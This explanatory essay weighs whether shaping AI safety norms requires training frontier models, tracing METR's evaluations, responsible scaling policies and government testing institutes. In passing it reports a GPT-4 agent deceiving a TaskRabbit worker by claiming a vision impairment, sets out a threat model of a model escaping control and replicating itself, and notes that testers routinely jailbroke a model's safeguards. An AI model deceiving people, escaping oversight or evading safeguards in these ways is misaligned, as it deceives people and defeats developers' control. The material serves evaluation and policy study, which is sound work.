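# Whether setting AI safety norms requires building frontier models

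## The claim that only frontier developers can set safety norms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Very few companies can train one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that there were three to five, all American, before the Chinese company DeepSeek caught up around the start of that year (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the best-known frontier developers.

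Many people who do not train frontier models also try to influence how the developers handle danger. Some of these outside norm-setters work at nonprofits such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities. Others work for governments, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or at universities, where researchers grade companies' disclosures and advise on legislation.

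Some frontier developers say openly that the technology could be catastrophic. They justify building it anyway partly by arguing that a company at the frontier can change how the whole industry behaves, while outsiders have far less influence or none. If outsiders can set norms just as well, a safety-minded company loses one of its main reasons to build.

### What it takes to set a norm

A safety norm is a practice that people expect developers to follow, whether because of custom, a public pledge or a law. One example is testing a model before its release to see whether it could help someone make a bioweapon. A norm has four stages: someone proposes the practice, a developer first adopts it, other developers follow, and someone gains the power to penalize developers who drop it. Different people can be responsible for different stages, and the order can vary. For example, a legislature can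 impose a practice that no developer has yet tried.

Embedded evaluation, in which outside staff work inside a developer with access to its non-public models, was partway through these stages in late 2026. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer admit such evaluators to check its safety practices and report incidents. It cited the precedent of bank regulators, who sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Anthropic committed to the practice immediately and called on governments to require it of its rivals. By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the whole industry. Anthropic can therefore claim early adoption, though credit for the proposal is less clear because the idea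 draws on bank regulation. Spread depends on Anthropic's rivals, and enforcement depends on legislation that Amodei was only beginning to outline.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, turned an industry custom into law. Anthropic endorsed the bill on the ground that it would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier companies already did. The bill added fines for companies that break the commitments in their own safety frameworks. Developers therefore adopted the norm before the state made it enforceable, and arguments about developers' influence often go wrong by failing to separate adoption from enforcement.

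### The case for building, premise by premise

Developers tend to give the argument in fragments. Pieced together, it runs roughly like this:

1. People believe a frontier developer's warnings and pledges, because the developer has something to lose by them.
2. A frontier developer has full access to the models that the norms concern.
3. It knows which safeguards are feasible, because it has had to build them and pay for them.
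4. Governments listen to it.

Conclusion: anyone who wants to shape safety norms should train frontier models. (Or *must* train them. The difference turns out to be most of the dispute.)

The best evidence that building frontier models makes a developer's warnings more credible is Anthropic's handling of its first model. The company had a version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and held it back for roughly six months by Amodei's account. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimated that the delay probably cost billions of dollars. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had issued similar warnings about AI, but many people in the AI safety community found Amodei more credible because of the delay. Issuing a warning requires no such sacrifice, and an outside group has no product to delay. However, this evidence concerns an audience that was already worried, and a commercial stake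 can also make people trust a company less. When Anthropic publicised an AI-powered cyberattack in 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" (rules written to suit the regulated company) were playing him, as Fortune (2025) reported. LeCun suspected that Anthropic wanted to regulate freely available models out of existence, an accusation that would be harder to sustain against a university.

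Amodei himself has lent support to the know-how premise. In an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) excerpted, he wrote that AI companies have the greatest expertise in using frontier models. But he was describing AI companies as a source of risk, and he gave their expertise as a reason for others to watch them. The claim that writing good rules takes tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people mostly pick up by doing, needs its own evidence. It is easier to accept that developers can show a safeguard is affordable by adopting it and continuing to sell their product, which rivals will find harder to dismiss than an outsider's estimate.

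Frontier developers also have access to government. Amodei testified before US senators in July 2023, when Anthropic was about two and a half years old. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* describes his hope that the company's growing heft will help him influence the industry's direction. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic wrote for Claude, similarly says that commercial success allows the company a greater impact on "policy issues and industry norms".

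People who debate AI safety online call this the "seat at the table" argument. The argument is that regulators take large companies more seriously than small ones or activists, so it is good if some of the large companies care about safety. Some people accept this reasoning but doubt that any existing company uses its seat well enough. Others object that a company at that table is helping to regulate itself. The reasoning also has a gap, because although governments clearly listen to developers, the argument works only if they listen to outsiders less, and on AI safety norms in particular.

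### What Anthropic argued in 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) gives the fullest defence of the premise about access. The company's later documents still cite this rationale, and people often treat it as the source of the claim about norms.

Anthropic wrote that a major reason for its existence is its belief that safety research has to be done on frontier models. It gave four arguments for this. The most serious dangers might arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models; one of its examples was Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow a written set of principles. Researchers need to see how methods and risks change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on large models could produce compelling evidence of it. It added in a footnote that using another developer's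 model through an API, the interface that lets outside programmers send a model requests, would not be enough for research on interpretability (what goes on inside a model), fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In its view, that research required systems developed in-house.

OpenAI made a similar argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, saying that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

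All of this is about research. Anthropic added that research alone is not enough, and that it is also important to build an organisation with the institutional knowledge to put new safety research into real systems quickly. That claim is about doing safety well, not about who can make rules for the industry. Anthropic came closest to discussing norms when it considered a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. Its role would then be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could set the norm by acting to prevent the development of dangerous systems.

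In 2023, Anthropic also announced plans to commit publicly to developing models past a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. Other developers later took up similar practices, but Anthropic presented these as plans for its own conduct, and the second gave the main role to an outside organisation.

Getting from the research claim to the claim about norms takes a further premise, namely that only the people who do the research can turn it into rules. This is doubtful on its face. Anthropic publishes much of its safety research, and outsiders can read it. Somebody could agree with the whole of *Core views* and still think that a government institute should write the norms. (Outsiders who must rely on what a developer chooses to publish are in a weaker position than those who can test for themselves, of course, and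 how much weaker is an empirical matter.)

### The race to the top

The claim about norms appears most clearly under the name "race to the top". In a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei defined this as pushing other companies to do the right thing by setting an example. His main example was interpretability. Anthropic funded a team for three or four years with no commercial return, and the work attracted job candidates. Amodei asked those who joined to tell the companies they had turned down why. Soon, he said, those companies had interpretability teams too. Anthropic then lost its hiring advantage and had to find another good practice to adopt first, which is how the race is supposed to continue.

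He explained his departure from OpenAI the same way. He said that arguing with someone else's vision from inside their company achieves little, whereas people copy a competitor that behaves differently and does well.

The four premises leave out this mechanism. It requires only that the company's rivals want the same engineers and customers, so it can work even if nobody believes the company or invites it to testify. A nonprofit can compete for some of those engineers but can't take customers from the rivals, so if the mechanism is as strong as Amodei thinks, building frontier models has a real advantage.

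Anthropic lists the idea among its official values. In *Making AI systems you can rely on*, the company says it aims to set the industry standard for safety and security and to drive others to do the same, though it also describes itself as one part of a wider effort that includes government, academia and nonprofits. Amodei gave the most developed version of the idea in a November 2026 essay, which described three routes of influence: other companies can adopt published safety techniques, responsible practices attract talent that rivals try to win back by adopting the same practices, and published analyses of risk improve public oversight. He called these effects very strong. His evidence in that passage is that once a few candidates have told a company why they chose Anthropic, it almost always becomes "much more interested" in the practice concerned. He does not say which practices or which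 companies, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts the essay's opening optimism about AI more than he argues for it, and the same criticism could largely apply to this passage.

### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

People who say that building frontier models lets a company set norms may mean three things. They may mean that building is necessary, so companies that don't build frontier models can't set norms. They may mean that it is sufficient, so if a company reaches the frontier and behaves well, other developers will follow. Or they may mean only that it helps, by making norms earlier, more widespread or stricter than they would otherwise be.

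OpenAI came closest to the necessity claim in its 2018 Charter. It wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective at addressing artificial general intelligence's impact on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This claim was about that impact as a whole, not just safety norms. OpenAI has since revised its principles, as Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reported.

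A norm for developers exists only if developers follow it, so the necessity claim is trivially true in the sense that some developer must be the first to adopt the norm. This does not mean that a developer must also propose, spread or enforce it, or that the first adopter must be a company founded for the sake of safety. The first adopter could be an ordinary company under pressure from a legislature. The more interesting version of the claim is that those other stages also require a developer, and that outsiders cannot get a practice adopted when no developer volunteers. A record of sensible outside proposals that were not adopted until a developer championed them would support this version, while a norm that outsiders designed and then got reluctant developers to follow would count against it.

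Hardly anyone, when asked directly, claims that a frontier developer's good example is enough to set norms. Amodei told Fridman that individual companies can help to start a race to the top, and that the industry's incentives would also need carefully targeted regulation. The post *Don’t rely on a race to the top* grants that Anthropic has never called the race sufficient, but adds that media coverage sometimes gives that impression. A frontier developer whose good practice others ignored or adopted late would refute the claim. The post offers a possible example in Anthropic, which was the first to publish a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a developer's rule that links levels of dangerous capability to the protections required before it continues. Amodei said at the CFR event that the other companies had all followed within a few months, but Meta took 17 months.

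The remaining claim, and the one Anthropic mostly makes, is that building frontier models helps. Amodei's stated aim in November 2026 was to reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which Anthropic did not exist. Askell and Carlsmith's document describes the company as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Both are comparisons with a world that nobody can observe, so they are hard to support or refute.

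The usual evidence that Anthropic influenced its rivals is that they adopted similar practices after it did. But Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that similar safety frameworks at rival companies do not show that Anthropic caused them, since all the companies faced the same regulatory pressure. Testimony from inside the rivals about why they adopted a practice would be better evidence. Amodei gave a second-hand account of this kind when he told Fridman that individuals at other companies responded to the publication of Anthropic's RSP by pushing harder for something similar. He has an interest in the claim, though it is specific enough to check.

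Amodei wrote that the race to the top works for any frontier developer but works better for the leading one. If so, Anthropic's practices should spread faster now that he can speak of its commercial lead than they did when TIME described it as the smallest and youngest company at the frontier. If they spread no faster, something other than Anthropic's position probably explains why they spread. Amodei also concedes in the same passage that being ahead accelerates the field, which has to be counted against any benefit.

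A single clear success by outsiders would be enough to refute the claim that setting safety norms requires building frontier models. A defender could narrow the claim, for example to norms about what happens inside a company before release, and the counterexample would then have to involve those norms. An outsider success would not show whether building frontier models is sufficient to set norms, because it provides no evidence about what happens when a well-behaved company reaches the frontier. Nor would it show that building doesn't help. Outsiders might have succeeded sooner with a friendly developer's support, or they might have succeeded only because such a developer adopted the norm first. Distinguishing these possibilities requires examining who did what at each stage of each norm's development, and who would have done it otherwise.

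## METR and the origin of capability evaluations and scaling policies

Two practices are now central to how frontier developers deal with severe risks. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a bioweapon. Responsible scaling policies (RSPs) make a developer's next step depend on the results. Both practices took shape in 2023, and METR, a nonprofit that does not train frontier models, had a large part in each.

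### How ARC Evals came to test GPT-4

The nonprofit METR started as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley research group founded by Paul Christiano. Beth Barnes led the team, and both she and Christiano had previously worked at OpenAI. According to METR's list of updates, the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC. In December it took the name METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

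METR argued on an early version of its home page that a company whose AI system brings a significant risk of global catastrophe should not be the only one to decide whether to develop or release it. Although the team had no right to see unreleased models, OpenAI voluntarily gave it early versions of GPT-4 to test before the public release on 14 March 2023. Anthropic gave it access to Claude. Three days after GPT-4's release, ARC published a notice about both evaluations, and METR still lists the notice among its research.

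OpenAI described some of the results in GPT-4's system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, limits and safety tests. ARC's preliminary finding was that the versions it tested could not replicate on their own. The card also described an agent running on GPT-4 that needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The agent asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve it and claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC Evals later said that this excerpt had received more attention than it expected.

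By March 2023, two frontier developers had let outsiders test their models for a catastrophic danger. No law required them to, and no company had yet published a responsible scaling policy.

### The first agent evaluations

ARC Evals chose to test for the danger of "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defined this as the ability of an AI agent to acquire resources, create copies of itself and adapt to new problems it meets in the wild. In rough outline, a model escapes its developer's control, either through theft or by itself. It earns or steals money, rents computers and runs copies of itself on them. When people shut down some of the copies, the others adapt. Kinniment and colleagues were also concerned more generally that once a system can do all this, it becomes much harder to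 limit what else it can do.

A language model only produces text, so the researchers had to turn it into an agent before they could test any of this. They wrote a scaffold, a program that connected the model to a computer. The scaffold sent the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of the kinds of action available. The model chose an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The scaffold carried it out and sent back the result, and the model chose its next action. A human overseer watched each run and could step in.

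The team built four such agents on versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks. These ranged from looking something up on Wikipedia to running a phishing campaign, which means tricking people into handing over their passwords. Each task represented part of the scenario, so the agents' successes and failures would show how far they were from completing all of it.

The agents were far from the threshold. They completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones. ARC Evals concluded that casual users who could not fine-tune these models (train them further) were very unlikely to get close to it. More worryingly, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released completed three more tasks than the early version. ARC Evals concluded that a developer's ordinary fine-tuning can raise these abilities significantly even if it has nothing to do with replication. An outside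 test of an early version can therefore understate the abilities of the model that the public gets. ARC Evals also warned that its tests could not rule out replication by the next generation of models without further tests during training.

ARC Evals called the work a pilot study, and its scores are long out of date, but the method has lasted better. *Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents* describes how an independent programmer wrote a new agent from scratch and reproduced the results. Anyone with access to a public model could run this kind of test, but running it before release or during training still required the developer's permission.

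### What the developers contributed

The general case for such tests came largely from inside a developer, DeepMind, which led the May 2023 paper *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues). The paper distinguished dangerous capability evaluations, which test what a model could do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to use its capabilities for harm. It listed nine capabilities worth testing for, including cyberattacks, manipulation, help with acquiring weapons and "self-proliferation", which is close to what ARC Evals had been measuring. It also argued that the results should inform decisions about training, releasing and securing a model, a proposal close to an RSP.

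The DeepMind-led paper was only partly a developer contribution. Its authors, who included Christiano, came from universities and nonprofits as well as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2023 few people were thinking about these questions, and they mostly knew each other. Still, the division of labour is fairly clear. ARC Evals built and ran working tests of replication, and the paper set out a wider programme that such tests could fit into. The developers also provided the models, which no outsider could have done. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have since given METR access and free tokens (units of model usage), which it uses for its evaluations and research.

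Promises to run such tests spread quickly. By September 2023, about half a year after ARC's notice, a number of AI companies had made pledges, announced by the White House, to test their systems for self-replication.

### The design of an RSP

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, posted on 26 September 2023, proposed that each developer decide in advance what to do about test results, which are of little use without such a plan. A good RSP has five parts: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability.

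METR uses bioweapons to show how the parts fit together. The limit is the point at which a model could noticeably increase the risk, for example by guiding a would-be terrorist through laboratory procedures that now require an expert. At that point the developer needs two protections. The first is some mix of usage restrictions, monitoring and training the model to refuse, so that no user inside or outside the company can get its help with a weapon. The second is security good enough to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could get round the restrictions. Evaluation means testing for the capability often enough to catch early warning signs.

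The response depends on which protection is missing. A developer that cannot prevent misuse must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. A developer that cannot prevent theft must secure the weights as well as it can and stop building models with such capabilities until its security improves. A developer with both protections can continue, which METR considered important because a model that knows enough biology to be dangerous is probably also useful for medical research. For accountability, others should be able to verify that the developer is keeping its commitments, outsiders should have the chance to criticise them, and the developer should not change the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

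The conditional form was meant to appeal to people who disagree about AI. Someone who thinks catastrophic capabilities are decades away loses little by agreeing to pause if such capabilities appear, and someone who wants a moratorium gets one when it matters most. But this works only if the tests are accurate, and METR warned that the science was very new and that it might not be possible to build tests that detect the danger without constant false alarms.

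METR also suggested an escape clause. A developer might in some scenarios continue scaling if other companies' scaling poses an unacceptable risk and the developer has exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe.

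METR credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design of responsible scaling policies (RSPs). It described RSPs as a first step that safety-concerned developers could take on their own, and as a testbed for later regulation. In October 2023, METR edited its post on RSPs after readers worried that the post seemed to offer them as a substitute for regulation.

### From one policy to twelve

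The order of events matters here, because anyone who looks only at publication dates will think that Anthropic came first:

- Early 2023: METR formulates the basic request to companies, with input from Christiano and other advisers, by the account that Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, gave as METR's policy director.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first RSP.
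- 26 September 2023: METR publishes its design, and mentions that it has been consulting with several parties about such policies.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework. Days later, at a summit in Seoul that South Korea and the UK hosted, 16 companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- February 2025: METR's list of published policies includes eight companies, among them Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.
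- December 2025: METR's comparison of policies covers 12 companies, according to Longterm Wiki.

Painter has an obvious interest in METR getting the credit. Anthropic had announced in March 2023 that it planned to make a public commitment of this general kind, so neither organisation can clearly claim the basic idea. METR has a stronger claim to the design, because its post sets out the reasoning at length, names the person responsible for much of it, and appeared too soon after Anthropic's policy to be a reaction to it. Anthropic's (2026) retrospective on the policy explains at length how the company had hoped the RSP would affect the industry, but does not discuss where the design came from.

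Anthropic claims that its RSP encouraged other companies to adopt somewhat similar standards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. This fits Amodei's idea of a race to the top, but at least two other factors also encouraged companies to adopt such standards.

The first was METR itself. Painter said that his organisation directly advises many companies on creating these policies. He said they ask whether a test measures added danger beyond what a Google search already provides, which evaluations to run, and whether the security requirements are commercially viable. One person told him that a startup at the frontier might have to move its whole team of 30 from research to security. He found that companies already have plenty of expertise in security measures and mainly need to know what others have committed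 to, which METR was well placed to tell them. In August 2025, METR also released its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, which anyone may copy.

The second was government. The Seoul signatories, who numbered up to 20 by 2025, promised to publish policies with capability thresholds and matching safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. At about that time, Painter noted that companies were still publishing their policies from one day to the next. This timing suggests that they were responding to the deadline, since companies merely following a competitor's example would have had no reason to finish in the same week.

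### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's original RSP set out safeguards for models of increasing capability, in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that could give real help to people of modest means who wanted a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

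Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this. Firstpost reported that Anthropic confirmed the change in a statement to Business Insider and attributed it to increased competition and a lack of effective regulation. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Anthropic also promises Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. METR has since reviewed parts of those reports.

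Anthropic gave a fuller explanation in its own post, and some of it is persuasive. Its ASL-3 safeguards had proved feasible, and it switched them on in May 2025. But the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. Anthropic added that some safeguards at higher levels may be impossible for a single company to implement. It cited a RAND report which found that the highest standard of security for model weights is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

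METR had anticipated much of this. Painter warned in early 2025 that it was becoming harder to use a model's failure on test tasks to argue that it couldn't do something dangerous. His example was RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR designed to take human experts eight hours. Models already performed about as well on them as the experts did after two hours. He expected that safety arguments would soon have to rest on controls and monitoring instead. He also wanted clearer terms for the escape clause, including what counts as advocating for state intervention and how a company should keep the public informed.

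METR's 2023 design did allow a developer to keep going because its rivals would, but only as an emergency measure that it had to declare, with an admission that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic compares poorly with that clause because it changed the rule before reaching the higher levels. In its favour, it announced the change openly, and its Risk Reports have to describe any gaps between its safeguards and what it recommends to the industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such commitments by AI companies as worthless. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and the changelog in the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions, four of them later than version 3.0. But a commitment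 to pause does little to bind a company that can withdraw it when pausing looks disadvantageous.

### The time horizon

METR's other widely used product is a measure of capability called the time horizon, which it proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to complete a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

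METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed (a geometric mean, which reduces the effect of a few very slow attempts). For some tasks it has to make do with estimates. It then has an AI agent try each task six times, and checks the runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. If *t* is the human time and *h* the model's horizon, the curve has the form

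p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β controls how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. This does not mean that every task of that length is a coin toss. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and varied on the rest. Nor is the horizon the time for which a model can work alone, since agents usually finish a task much faster than people do.

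In March 2025 METR found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about 50 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, found that progress had sped up, with a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. By then the tasks could no longer measure the best models precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had predicted only two months earlier that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. METR eventually marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

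In November 2026, METR released an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the current figure as about one human working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The models did worse on the tasks in the update that call for judgment. They also designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar".

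The trend in METR's time horizons looks solid, but the exact values look much less so. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The largest doubt is about how well the horizons apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about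 tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's measure were 33 times higher than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times higher than Google's.

People still use the benchmark. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who described it as many people's first introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal. OpenAI compared its models' performance on its employees' real tasks with their performance on METR's original tasks. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that some 30 governments back. Readers often read more into the chart than METR intended. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that it doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace or how likely an AI takeover is.

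METR's measure helps determine which capabilities people debate, but it is not itself a safety norm because it doesn't require anyone to act when results rise. METR could test public models whenever it liked, so it didn't have to wait for a developer to adopt anything. Companies now partly use METR's units even when they dispute what its chart implies.

### Whether the RSP needed a frontier company to go first

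A defender of building frontier models can accept all of this and reply that the RSP was different, because METR's design would have remained a proposal without a frontier company willing to adopt it.

The claim that setting safety norms requires building frontier models is partly right. METR designed RSPs for developers that were already concerned about safety, so it needed one to volunteer, and Anthropic did. Anthropic then built classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. It showed that a company could run the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost and stay in business, which METR could not have demonstrated. Painter also observed that having such a policy leads companies to hire more people for security and safety, because leaders realise that missing safeguards could one day hold up their next model. A policy that a nonprofit publishes but no company adopts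 does not create that incentive.

The reply also holds only if nobody else would have gone first, which is much less likely. OpenAI had let ARC Evals test GPT-4 before any RSP existed. DeepMind staff had led the paper arguing that evaluations should guide training and release. OpenAI published its own framework three months after Anthropic, soon enough to suggest that it was already thinking along these lines. By October 2023, METR could also point to discussions of responsible scaling by two politicians, Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, and a California state senator. If Anthropic had not existed, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would probably have published something similar within a year or so, perhaps with weaker commitments. That policy would still have come from a frontier developer, but nobody would have had to found a new company to produce it.

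Anthropic's example also seems to have had less effect on companies further from its way of thinking. Meta published its policy only just before the Paris summit. For Meta and the other late adopters, their promise to governments in Seoul explains the timing better than competition with Anthropic. It is fair to object that the governments had an easier job because three leading developers already had policies to point to. This is probably the best argument that Anthropic's early adoption mattered beyond the first few months.

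Norms that companies adopt voluntarily are also hard to enforce. Outsiders had designed the pause that Anthropic promised, but only Anthropic could carry it out, and METR had no way to make it do so. The Seoul commitments carried no penalties. California, New York and the EU have since made part of the norm law by requiring frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic still publishes one, but the laws did not prevent it from removing the pause.

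## Government institutes that test models they did not build

METR could test an unreleased model only when the developer agreed, and it could not make a developer keep a promise. A government looks better placed because it can pass laws, pay for a large staff and draw on its intelligence agencies. In 2023 the UK and the US each set up an institute to test frontier models. Neither institute trains such models, so their record is good evidence of what a state can do without a frontier developer's experience.

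### How the institutes began

In June 2023, the UK's technology department employed one AI researcher, according to an account by the British institute's chair (UK AISI, 2024). That November, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched AISI at an international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute had two dozen researchers when it published *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* a few months later, and over 30 by May 2024. Its website now reports over 100 technical staff, including senior recruits from AI companies. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

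The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document of the AI Safety Institute (AISI), describes a research body. The government argued that it needed to understand AI better to make effective policy, and it wanted AISI to supply evidence and technical tools. The government did not give AISI legal power to demand a model from anyone. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI still has no such power and relies on developers' goodwill.

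At Bletchley, companies agreed that governments should test their models before release, and UK AISI presented its early tests as a way of putting that agreement into practice. OpenAI and Anthropic had already let ARC Evals test their models before release, but governments spread the practice and provided a publicly funded tester.

The US institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In April 2024 the US and UK institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

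Both institutes' names lost the word "safety" in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British institute's work seems to have changed less than its name. Its founding document had covered both safety and security, and after the renaming it published research on whether chatbots misinform voters and how much AI raises productivity at work. The American institute was renamed under an administration that had scrapped AI security reviews it called overly burdensome, Cybersecurity Dive reported. CAISI continued to test models, and some of its published work concerned Chinese ones. In late 2025 it judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but less capable than the leading American models.

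### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In autumn 2024 the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. The scores are now only of historical interest, but the procedure is still worth examining because the institutes described it in more detail than usual.

Anthropic gave both institutes access for a limited period. Staff first ran trial versions of their tests on a small set of tasks and checked the results by hand, looking for faults in their own set-up, such as a poor prompt, that might be holding the model back (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They fixed these faults before running the full tests. This step matters because a tester who fails to bring out a model's full abilities will report it as less dangerous than it is. For many tasks, staff turned the model into an agent, much as ARC Evals had done with GPT-4.

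The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. For comparison, the institutes ran the same tests on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives these headline scores:

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
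| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK: cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model (100% = the most that humans managed) | 57% | 48% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% |

Some of these differences mean very little. The institutes measured uncertainty by the standard error, *s*/√*N*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores on individual tasks and *N* is the number of tasks. On the 40 public challenges, scores of 32.5% and 35% correspond to 13 and 14 challenges solved. If a solved challenge counts as 1 and an unsolved one as 0, the standard error is about √(0.325 × 0.675 / 40), or 7 percentage points, which is nearly three times the gap between the models.

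The US institute asked the model multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research in biology. The model did much worse than human experts on most of them. But when the testers gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. AISI also ran biology tests but chose not to publish the results.

The clearest finding was that both institutes could get past the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The US institute used publicly available jailbreaks, and most of them worked. AISI added some of its own and found that it could get past the safeguards routinely.

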